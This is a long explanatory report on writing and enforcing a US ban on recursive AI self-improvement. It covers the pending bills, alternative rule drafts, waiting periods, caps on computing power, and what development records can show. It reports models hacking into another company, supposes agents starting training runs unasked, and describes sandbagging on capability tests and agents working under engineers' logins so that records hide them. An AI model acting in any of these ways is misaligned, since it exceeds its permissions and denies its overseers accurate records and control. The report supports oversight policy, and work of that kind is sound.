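# Enforcing a national ban on recursive AI self-improvement: inspecting development records and verifying compliance

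## What recursive self-improvement is and who has proposed to ban it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. It became a subject of legislation in the United States in 2026. By then, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, had given AI a growing share of their own research and programming. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, without the knowledge of its staff (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, 2026). On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, wrote that the industry must slow down. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, replied the same day that this did not go nearly far enough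 and called for a ban on self-improving AI.

Such a ban would forbid a way of making models, so understanding what it would cover requires some knowledge of how developers make them.

### How developers make a frontier model

A large AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A computation called a training run sets the weights automatically, and it can occupy many thousands of chips for months. In the first phase, the model predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and the training software measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. In the second phase, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the software scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour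 more likely. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

Most of the human work is preparing for that computation and evaluating the model it produces. Researchers try changes to the model's design or training method on small models first, because a full-size run costs too much to use on an untested idea. Engineers write the software that spreads the calculation over all those chips. Other staff gather and filter the data, and build the tasks and scoring programs for the second phase. Testers check the finished model for skills, faults and dangerous abilities, and their findings shape the next round. Someone also has to decide which ideas get computing time, when the full-size run starts, and whether the company releases the result.

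AI systems now take part in all of these stages. They write code, launch experiments and summarise the results, produce training data, and score other models' answers. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The same trend prompted one of the bills below. Its sponsors say that the most advanced systems at the largest developers "are not always the ones the public sees" (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). This matters to inspectors because a model can spend months building other models before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

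### Partial automation and full RSI

AI R&D automation is the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems carry out, which can range from none to all of it. When the share is low, a researcher asks a model to write a function and checks the result. When it is higher, the model proposes a hundred experiments, writes the code for them and runs them overnight, and a person then picks the three worth pursuing. In full RSI, no human takes part in building the successor. Cases just short of full RSI are awkward because people still sign the approvals but no longer read or understand what they are approving.

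Anthropic has reported partial recursive self-improvement but wrote of the full kind, "We are not there yet", adding that it was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. On 30 November, Amodei also wrote that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to "in the near future" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). The same article cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Press accounts suggest that OpenAI's public position is similar. A Bulgarian news article, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, describes recursive self-improvement as not yet possible and reports that both companies have warned it would make loss of human control easier.

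The recursive part of self-improvement causes alarm because each speed-up can lead to another. Suppose that one model takes 12 months to build and that each model halves the time needed to build its successor. The building times are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 24 months, however many generations follow. Real development would be less regular, because training runs and experiments take computing time, which a smarter researcher, human or not, can reduce only so far. But if building times keep shrinking like this, people will soon not have enough time to examine one model before the next one exists.

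Some researchers doubt that any recursive self-improvement (RSI) is under way. Scientific American reported that Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described the big AI companies as jumping on a "hype train". Other sceptics read Anthropic's warnings as business strategy. If they are right, a ban on full RSI would do little harm and catch nobody, but a regulator would still have to establish that nobody was doing it.

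A larger difficulty is that people use one name for both things. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he said AI was already improving itself rapidly through recursive self-improvement, according to the Los Angeles Times. In November he described AI that builds its successors unaided as still to come. Noah Smith applied the term to any use of AI to design better AI when he introduced *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, an essay in Noahpinion by staff of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Amodei's two statements are compatible if the first refers to RSI in the broad sense and the second to full RSI, but legislators have to choose which one to ban. A ban on RSI in the broad sense would outlaw work that frontier developers do every day. By the developers' own account, nobody has achieved full RSI, so a ban on it would not restrict anyone until people no longer had any part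 in the process.

### What the proposals would forbid

Of the proposals, Khanna's targets self-improvement most directly. On 28 September he told CNBC that he planned to introduce a Human Control Over AI Act, and gave the network a summary of the bill. Stan (2026) relayed the contents in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, without having seen the bill. It would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that, without human direction, alter their basic goals or the controls that confine them and shut them down. The ban would lift once federal safeguards are in place and an agency has approved the activity, so it is closer to a licensing scheme that initially grants no approvals than to a permanent prohibition.

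A new federal agency would write safety rules, license the training and deployment of models, audit frontier models and regulate the advanced chips that developers use. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the agency, but the summary does not specify what they could open and read. The summary also provides criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, containment or logging. Logging matters because an inspector who arrives after the fact has little other evidence.

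Its central term is also imprecise. Khanna has explained recursive self-improvement as "AI that isn't being trained anymore by human beings", in an interview that the news agency IANS reported in *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Taken literally, that phrase doesn't distinguish recursive self-improvement from ordinary training, since a training run is an automatic computation whoever starts it. He presumably means the human decisions and labour around the run, which a legal definition would have to name. "Self-improving" can also mislead because it suggests a program that rewrites itself, whereas developers today use one model to help build a separate one. A ban on models that alter themselves might not cover this main case.

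Khanna told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement is beyond present capability and that governments should act before companies reach it. He also wants a treaty with China that would ban it and require monitoring of frontier developers. As far as news reports show, he had not introduced his own bill by early December 2026, and there is no public text to check the summary of his proposal against.

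The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has gone further. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The Standard reported in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* that both versions went to committee. RSI appears in only one of the bill's several parts.

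The bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive ability across most fields, or that can act to destroy or disempower humanity. There is no accepted test for either condition. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across a broad range of abilities become unacceptable.

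Besides the ban, the bill would temporarily pause work on advanced AI systems, generally defined as those whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold each year. Ten thousand chips that each carry out 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach it in about twelve days. Until the department had its full staff and its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. An inspector enforcing the pause would not need to know whether a person or a model had written the code, because any covered training run would be a breach. The pause seems to leave a gap, because The Standard describes it as covering work on large systems. A developer could apparently keep using an existing model to invent better training methods, test them on small systems, and have them ready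 when the pause ended.

The bill covers RSI in its list of dangerous capabilities. In the sponsors' release, which the Orlando Advocate printed as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", and he listed that capacity alongside the ability to develop biochemical weapons. The words "instead of humans" suggest that the ban would cover full RSI, or something near it, but not AI that merely assists people. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report from the Hong Kong outlet HK01, says the draft bars anyone from developing, deploying, possessing or funding systems that show precursor features of superintelligence, including recursive self-improvement, evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The release is milder. It has the department supervise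 the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, which implies that a developer could keep a system after removing them. The difference matters a good deal to a developer whose current model is already competent at AI research.

The Department of Artificial Intelligence would be a cabinet-level department. It would monitor frontier systems at all stages of their lifecycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that developers would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and that it could inspect models before release and order a developer to disconnect, modify or disable a dangerous system. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. These provisions would give the department strong powers over finished models. Its lifecycle monitoring should also include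 development, but the sponsors' release does not list a power to read a developer's code history or experiment logs.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would require the federal government to monitor AI self-improvement but would not prohibit any of it. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the bill in the House in the summer of 2026. They were responding to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. The bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, to track how well AI systems can research and develop further AI systems on their own. Federal pre-release tests would have to measure that ability directly.

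The bill would also let federal evaluators request internal figures on AI-driven development from companies that have testing agreements with the government, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. These figures would include estimates of how much work is completed without human review, and the methods behind those estimates. Nothing in the published summaries of the other two bills comes as close to measuring the difference between partial automation and full RSI. The power is weak, though, because evaluators can only request the figures, developers produce the figures themselves, and the arrangement covers only developers that have agreed to work with the government. The figures would still give a later ban a baseline, without which nobody outside a company can say whether AI does a fifth of the research there or nearly all of it.

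The main alternative to a ban is the federal legislation that Amodei (2026) sketched in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. This would set a minimum length for every step in the shrinking series above at which a new model starts work on its successor. The evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees, and the government could block models that failed independent tests, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported.

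Amodei rejects pausing or halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic sells the models that a halt would stop, which is a reason for some caution about his judgement of feasibility. Casar replied on the day of the essay that blog posts were nice but laws were better. In the same Common Dreams report, safety experts argued that the scheme would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

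An inspector would need different evidence under each of these schemes. The Sanders–Casar bill would require showing that a system has a forbidden capacity, which an inspector can do by testing the system. Khanna's proposal targets developers that let AI build a successor. To show that this happened, an inspector would have to reconstruct how people and machines divided the work, which the finished model may not reveal. To check compliance with a waiting period, an inspector would need two dates and a record of what the developer used the model for between them.

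### The political position in December 2026

None of the bills has become law, and President Trump opposes binding rules. Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard. Khanna and Sanders propose licensing, and a statute requiring it would override the order. On 29 September Trump told reporters that the technology companies would be "policing each other", and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary. Common Dreams, which reported both remarks, also quotes Johnson's earlier argument that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people at the frontier to know the technology. That objection applies equally to enforcement, since a regulator would also have to understand what it inspected. Johnson had already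 refused to recall the House for an emergency session, arguing that the United States would lose the race to China.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, HK01 reported, and will take control in January 2027. The day after the election, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original backers of the Casar bill, demanded that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence top the party's agenda from day one. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors must reintroduce theirs. Sanders intends to do so in January, according to TechRadar.

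Trump's term runs until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so a ban before then would need many Republican votes or a change of position by the White House. Republicans have shown more interest in weaker measures. Harrigan co-sponsors the monitoring bill, and in September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, as ExecutiveGov noted in *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Monitoring therefore has better prospects than a ban in the next two years.

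If a ban did pass, an enforcement agency would face a chain of questions, in which a failure at any point undoes the work at the others:

- Is the rule precise enough for an inspector to look at a particular project and tell whether it breaks the rule?
- Do developers keep records that show which decisions people made and which ones AI systems made?
- Can anyone prove that those records are complete and that nobody has altered them?
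- Does the government have the legal power to demand them, and does the US Constitution allow it to use that power?
- Who has the skill and the time to read them?
- How would the agency find work that nobody has declared to it?
- What would a breach cost the developer, and what could the government do if the work moved abroad?

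## Writing a rule that an inspector can test

Legislators could write a ban on recursive self-improvement in at least five ways. They could forbid developers to build a model without human involvement, limit the share of the research that AI does, or require that a responsible person understand every change. They could also regulate something easier to measure than who did the work, by making developers wait before a new model works on its successor, or by capping the capability or computing power that goes into AI research. Each version would leave developers different ways to comply with its wording without changing what they do.

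### Outcomes and red lines

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against the simpler approach of defining banned AI by the harm it could cause (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). If a law forbids whatever could cause human extinction, the post argues, it cannot apply until the harm has happened, when nobody is left to enforce it. This is slightly overstated, because the word "could" lets a regulator act earlier, but the regulator would then have to prove a prediction in court. The same defect affects the part of the Sanders–Casar definition of superintelligence that covers AI that can act to destroy or disempower humanity.

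The lawyer's model is arms control, which restricts things an inspector can weigh or measure, such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that carries 500 kg for 300 km. For AI, the equivalent might be a limit on a system's ability to copy itself unaided or to deceive people systematically, though the lawyer offers these only as illustrations. A developer that crossed the limit would be liable regardless of intent, as exporters of restricted software already are under US law. Unlike plutonium, however, deception has no agreed unit of measurement. The lawyer expects policymakers to limit computing power instead, because they can measure it, and expects developers' counsel to find ways around the limit.

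AI researchers have described the same tension. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them, from frontier developers, universities and elsewhere, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews covered red lines, which are limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Twenty of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, yet they split over whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems in applying them. A forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. A scientist at a frontier developer called verification "a nightmare". The interviews also touched on compilers, which translate code for a chip and make it run faster. Software has therefore been improving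 software for decades, and there is no obvious minimum for what counts as "self-improvement".

Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often without prompting. Their suggestions included mandatory reports on how far a developer has automated its research. The sample was small and not random (182 people received invitations), and the interviews took place before 2026. The paper's examples of red lines are benchmark scores and phrases such as "autonomous self-improvement", so the scepticism about red lines applies less to a rule about dates or computing power.

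### No human involvement

This draft bans only full RSI. Khanna's explanation of his bill suggests a rule like this, as does Casar's phrase "instead of humans". To prove a breach, an inspector would have to show that no person took part in building the successor during months of work inside a large company. One instruction or signature would be a defence, so a developer could comply by employing somebody to start each training run and sign for the result.

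A developer could automate nearly everything and still comply with such a law. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a description of the steps of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. At the fourth step, Claude starts most of the agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own), hundreds or thousands run at once, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny wrote in July that Anthropic was on the third step and pushing towards the fourth. Steering counts as human involvement, so a company on the fourth step would still be within the law.

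In 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, used stronger wording when it called for a ban on AI that can replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Requiring "assistance" means that a person would have to do some of the work as well as approve it. A statute would have to specify how much, partly because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to follow. Specifying an amount would make the rule a limit on the share of the work that AI may do.

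### A limit on AI's share of the work

A limit of, say, half requires a list of things to count. The most developed list is in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which Denain, Kwon and Ho published in June 2026. The title refers to the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation. The paper divides a frontier developer's research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI systems automate it. Denain, Kwon and Ho based the ratings on their own judgement, and they present the list as a first attempt.

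Anthropic has applied the scale to itself. At one of the upper levels, AI "leads", which means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues report that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, and that more than 90% of the work was at the level "AI collaborates" or higher. In May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into its systems. If the law limited AI's share of the work to half, Anthropic would comply by the first measure and violate the limit by the other two.

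To prove a breach, an inspector would need a complete inventory of the developer's tasks, a rating for each, and an expert who could defend the ratings against the company's own experts. The developer could easily lower the figure. If AI leads 60 of 100 tasks and people lead the other 40, managers could split each human-led task in two, which would cut AI's share from 60% to 43% (60 of 140) without changing anyone's work. They could also have staff step in briefly during AI-led tasks and report those tasks as collaboration. A regulator could prevent some of this by setting the list of tasks itself, but it would have to revise the list as the work changed.

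Inspectors could measure the effect of automation instead of counting tasks, but the measurements are too imprecise to support a prosecution. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the law forbade anything above a doubling, the prosecution and the defense could both cite this estimate.

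### A requirement that somebody understands

The definition of "leads" requires a person to approve the output but not to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. A law could forbid developers to put any change into a frontier model unless a responsible person understands it. This would address people's worries about automated research more directly than a limit on AI's share would, but it would also forbid some current practice. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world".

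The law would need to specify what people must understand. Nobody can fully explain why a large model's weights produce a particular answer, so a requirement to explain the model itself would ban every large model. Bodkin and colleagues would sensibly expect staff to know a change's design, how the code behaves and how the team arrived at it, but not the root causes of the model's behaviour.

The evidence for this draft is mostly what staff know, so an inspector would have to question them, which is the idea behind the comprehension audits that the paper proposes. The questioning has to happen soon after a change is made, because engineers who understood the change may later forget it, and those who never understood it can study it before the interview. A developer could prepare its staff with summaries that the model wrote. It could also divide a change among ten people who each understand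 a tenth of it. Bodkin and colleagues do not fully avoid this problem, because they let a team's members meet the standard collectively.

### A waiting period

Amodei's speed limit would make a new frontier model wait 60 to 90 days before it could help to improve later ones. This avoids the question of who did the work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a news article. It would keep automated research from accelerating out of control and give people time to study a model before it helped to build the next. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

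Anthropic's waiting period lasts 14 days and exempts safety work. Reports differ on whether it has begun. Freedom Bunker says Anthropic "now bars" new frontier models from the restricted research, while the Reuters article in The Straits Times says the company "will adopt" the wait. Reuters is the better source. Amodei describes the company's measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time.

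The wait limits the pace of development. If the wait is *W* days, building a model takes *B* days, and every model helps to build the next one, there can be at most 365/(*W* + *B*) generations a year.

| Wait | Generations a year with a 30-day build | Generations a year if building takes almost no time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | No fixed limit |
| 14 days | 8 | 26 |
| 60 days | 4 | 6 |
| 90 days | 3 | 4 |

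A 90-day wait would therefore limit the chain to about four generations a year, no matter how fast AI became at building models. It would not cap how much better each generation was than the last, and older models could continue doing research during each wait.

An inspector can check this rule by comparing when the training run saved the finished weights with when the developer first used them for research. Computers record both times automatically, often in more than one place, because the software that assigns chips to jobs and the storage system keep separate logs. A single research job inside the window proves a breach. Records are much weaker evidence of authorship. If a model suggests an idea in conversation and an engineer types it up the next morning, the code history shows the engineer's name, just as it would if the engineer had thought of it alone.

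If the 90-day clock starts when training ends, a developer could keep a run open for months and use its checkpoints for research in the meantime. The law could prevent this by starting a clock for every checkpoint, so that the developer could not use any weights for research until they had existed unchanged for 90 days. The law also has to define what counts as a new frontier model. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and a developer in that position would have an incentive to call the later ones updates. The rule should also cover outside users, or a rival could rent the model and use it for research on its release date.

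The exemption for safety work is the largest gap. Some exemption is necessary, because the wait is meant to let people study the model, often with the model's own help. But an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and staff who spend the wait on safety studies with a new model will get ideas for the next one. To apply the exemption, an inspector needs to know what the work was for as well as the two timestamps, and the developer labels the work's purpose.

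Critics have said more about the length of the wait than about its loopholes. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, called Amodei's waiting periods "too fast". He said that the industry could still get "dangerously close to the line" and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reported. The arithmetic partly supports him. If AI cut the time needed to build a model from a year to 30 days, a developer could get through three generations a year under a 90-day wait. Amodei wrote that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own delay. That addresses the worry about an instant chain reaction, but not Yoon's objection about speed. Congress could meet that objection by choosing a longer wait, which would be no harder to check.

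Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to a different part of Amodei's plan. They argue that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model might pose later, so companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for safety thresholds, pre-release tests and an agency that has to decide whether to extend the wait for a particular model, but a fixed wait doesn't require that judgement. Amodei assumes the opposite, that careful training and better ways of looking inside a model can make the risks very small.

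In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz similarly doubts that anyone could specify the risk reports in Amodei's plan so that an unwilling developer would find them hard to game. He adds that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, a California law, and has another that it treats as the real one.

### Caps on computing power and capability

Lifland, Halstead, Dean and Larsen proposed two kinds of cap in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026. They call the ideas tentative and spent about a week on them. The cap on computing power would require a frontier developer to devote at least 70% of its computing power to inference for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable, including training runs. Raising the customer share to 100% would amount to a pause.

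Proving a breach requires adding up chip-hours. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check that the work it reported as serving customers actually served them. A developer could technically comply by paying another firm to generate training data with the developer's own model and buying the data back, so the proposal forbids buying AI-generated data and training on customers' data. Under a full pause, a developer might also generate a large stock of data to use after the pause ended.

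Safety research is again the hardest category to police. Lifland and his co-authors think a regulator would struggle to separate it from capability research, because the developer knows more about the work and most projects mix the two. They would require the developer to publish the results and, with a few exceptions, the code. A company that did capability research under the safety heading would then pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. An auditor would mainly have to check that the work was public. The drawback is that developers may keep their best methods out of their safety experiments for fear of leaks. The proposal starts with a safety share of around 5%, small enough to be harmless if developers used all of it for capability research, and raises it once the system works.

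The other version caps the capability of the models that do the research. Its simplest form would bar any AI system from conducting or assisting AI research until at least nine months after its training. That is at least three times as long as Amodei's wait, and if each model took 30 days to build, it would allow little more than one generation a year. The public would probably have each model before the developer's own researchers could use it for AI research, so outsiders could examine it during the wait. Auditors would have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research, which the AI Futures Project considers feasible "with some iteration".

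The limit could instead be a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A model's score is a better indicator of its danger than its age is, but a developer could train the model to do badly on the tests. The proposal suggests ways to detect this that a date limit would not require, such as giving the model extra training on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability.

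Lifland and his co-authors regard all these caps as substitutes for regulating risk directly, which they would prefer. Independent assessors would estimate the danger that each company's work posed, and the law might set a maximum of 1% existential risk a month. They acknowledge that this system would be more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. It also depends on the kind of judgement that Westover and Sheffield, from the same organisation, consider unreliable.

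### Five events under the five drafts

The differences are easier to see in particular cases. Suppose the model doing the work finished training 30 days ago and none of the work is safety research. Suppose also that the law sets the share limit at half of all tasks, the wait at 90 days and the cap at 5% of the developer's computing power.

| Event | No human involvement | AI leads over half of tasks | Nobody understands the change | 90-day wait | 5% cap on research computing |
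|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer accepts code that an AI suggested | Lawful | Lawful: the engineer leads | Lawful if the engineer can explain the code | Breach | Lawful: uses almost no computing |
| Agents tune settings overnight towards a human goal | Lawful: a person set the goal | Adds to AI's share | Unclear: staff may know which settings won but not why | Breach | Counts towards the 5% |
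| A model writes most of its successor's training data | Lawful if people planned the data and the training | One task among many, or most of the work if the law counts words | Lawful if staff can explain how they specified and filtered the data | Breach | Counts heavily towards the 5% |
| Agents design and merge a change that a manager approves unread | Probably lawful: approval is involvement | Adds to AI's share | Breach, unless someone else understands it | Breach | Counts slightly towards the 5% |
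| Agents start a successor's training run unasked | Breach only if people had no part in the design either | Adds one task | Lawful if staff understand the design | Breach | Breach if the run takes research over 5% |

The wait has the same result in every row because it depends on the model's age, not on what anyone did. This makes it easy to enforce but rather blunt. The engineer in the top row breaks the law by accepting one line of code from a new model, so a statute would probably need an exception for trivial help. If the model were 91 days old, all five events would be lawful, including the training run that no one requested. A capability cap would work in much the same way, since it also depends on which model did the work.

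A training run that nobody requested most resembles what people fear, and of the drafts, only the wait clearly forbids it. Legislators could separately prohibit any training run above a stated size unless a named person has ordered it. An inspector could then compare the list of large runs with the list of orders, and any run without a matching order would be a breach, whatever the age of the model that started it. The order would not prove that the person understood the run.

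## What a model's development records contain and what they can show

If an honest developer gave an inspector every file it has, the inspector could establish what the company trained, on which chips, from what data and when, usually to the minute. The inspector would also find plenty of work that AI agents did, but could not reliably estimate AI's share of the model's design, because many of the decisions that shaped the model leave no record of whether a person or an AI first proposed them.

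An inspector would have to piece together the history of a model's development from many systems, because no single log covers it. Different teams run these systems, which may use different names for the same experiment. Developers keep the records for other purposes, such as finding out why a run crashed, dividing up computing time and undoing mistakes.

### The records and who writes them

| Record | What it captures | Who or what writes it | What it reveals about provenance |
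|---|---|---|---|
| Planning documents and messages | Goals, proposals, objections, decisions | Staff, often with AI help | Who put an idea forward, but not where they got it |
| Agent transcripts | A person's instructions, the agent's replies, the commands it ran and their results | The agent software | What AI did and what somebody asked it to do |
| Code history | Each accepted change to the software, with a name and a time | Version-control software, using a name that the user sets | Which account submitted the change, but not who composed it |
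| Experiment tracker | The settings, code version and results of each experiment | The experiment's own code | What the team tried, including the failures |
| Job scheduler | Which job used which chips, and for how long | The scheduling software | When work happened, how much computing it took and whose account started it |
| Data histories | Where each dataset came from and how the team filtered it | Partly software, partly staff | Which model generated the data, if somebody kept the label |
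| Review approvals | Who approved a change or a training run, and when | The reviewer, usually by clicking a button | That somebody approved, but not that they read it |
| Checkpoints | The weights at one moment | The training software | The stages of a run and their dates |
| Test results | The model's scores and faults | Testers and scoring programs | Which findings were available to the designers of the next model |

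The scheduler, the tracker and the training software make their entries automatically, so an honest company's records of times and quantities are good evidence. Staff write planning documents to persuade colleagues and often fill in approvals to satisfy a procedure, so both are weaker evidence of where an idea came from.

Most of these systems use the account that issued a command to identify who acted. If agents have their own accounts, an inspector can separate their jobs from the staff's without opening a transcript. But the scheduler, the tracker and the code history will all attribute an agent's work to an engineer if the agent uses that engineer's login.

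Transcripts are the richest of these records, and researchers can already study them in bulk. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people to learn how people direct the tool. The company's internal records are far larger. About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and monitoring software analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. A separate program examines transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that this is one or two in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

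### One change, from proposal to finished model

An invented case shows how the records relate to each other. A researcher called Ana writes in her team's planning document that the next model should cost 5% less to train. She asks an AI agent for ideas, and it reviews the results of earlier experiments and lists twenty. One idea concerns the size of the changes that training software makes to the model's weights, which shrink during a run on a schedule that researchers set in advance. The agent suggests a schedule that keeps the changes large for longer and then shrinks them quickly. Ana tells it to test whatever looks best.

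Overnight the agent writes code for the new schedule and launches 200 training runs on small models. The transcript contains Ana's request, the twenty ideas, the code and the agent's stated reasons for picking the new schedule. The experiment tracker has 200 new entries, and the best version reaches the usual error with 4% less computing. All the jobs in the scheduler carry Ana's name, because the agent used her account. They started at 2 a.m., three seconds apart, so an inspector could tell that software launched them, but not whether it was an agent or an ordinary script.

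In the morning Ana reads the agent's summary, has a chatbot turn it into a one-page proposal and posts it under her own name. At a meeting that afternoon, a colleague doubts that the saving will hold for the full-size model and suggests a trial on a medium-sized one. Everyone agrees, but nobody takes minutes, so the only record is a calendar entry for a half-hour meeting of five people. The trial works. The agent goes through eleven drafts to write the final code, which is forty lines long. The version-control software combines the drafts into a single change and lists Ana as its author. A second engineer approves the change four minutes after it arrives.

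Six weeks later the full-size run starts. The new schedule is three numbers in a settings file. It affects every weight in every checkpoint, but so does everything else the team has changed since the last model. The test results show that the new model is better than the old one, but not which change made it better.

With the transcript, an inspector could tell that AI proposed the change, wrote it and tested it on small models, while people set the goal and approved the result. The inspector could not tell who suggested the medium-sized trial, and that suggestion was probably the most useful thing a person contributed. Without the transcript, the planning document, the code history and the approval would all name people, and the project would look like human research with some oddly timed jobs. A law that relied on provenance would therefore have to require developers to keep transcripts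 and specify for how long.

A frontier model incorporates many such changes, and few are this tidy. Bodkin and colleagues use the contribution as the unit of work in their comprehension audits. They define it by its purpose and effect because one contribution may involve hundreds of commits (saved changes to the code) or hundreds of agents running at once.

### Where authorship disappears

Ana's forty lines are an example of the most common gap. Version-control software takes the author's name from a setting on the user's computer. Some coding tools add a line that credits the AI, but users can turn this off, and code that someone pastes from a chat window has no such line. Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of all public commits on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, or 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That count presumably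 includes only commits that the tool marked, in which case it is a minimum.

Comparing the finished code with an AI's earlier output would not reliably recover the link either. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, describes how Dan Blanchard, the maintainer of chardet, used an AI agent to rewrite it in about five working days in March 2026. Chardet is a widely used software library that detects how text is encoded. A similarity detector measured less than 1.3% structural overlap between the rewrite and earlier versions. Blanchard did this openly, and the resulting dispute is about copyright, but the case shows that an agent can reproduce a program's function in new code that has almost no resemblance to the old. Developers will also do this innocently whenever they have an agent tidy up old code.

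Conversations can make it hard to tell from the records whether an idea came from a person or an AI. If Ana mentions the agent's idea to another team over lunch, that team's records will begin with a human suggestion. If the idea was hers and she typed it to the agent in one line, the transcript will contain that line followed by pages of AI work. An inspector who measured authorship by the volume of text would get both cases wrong.

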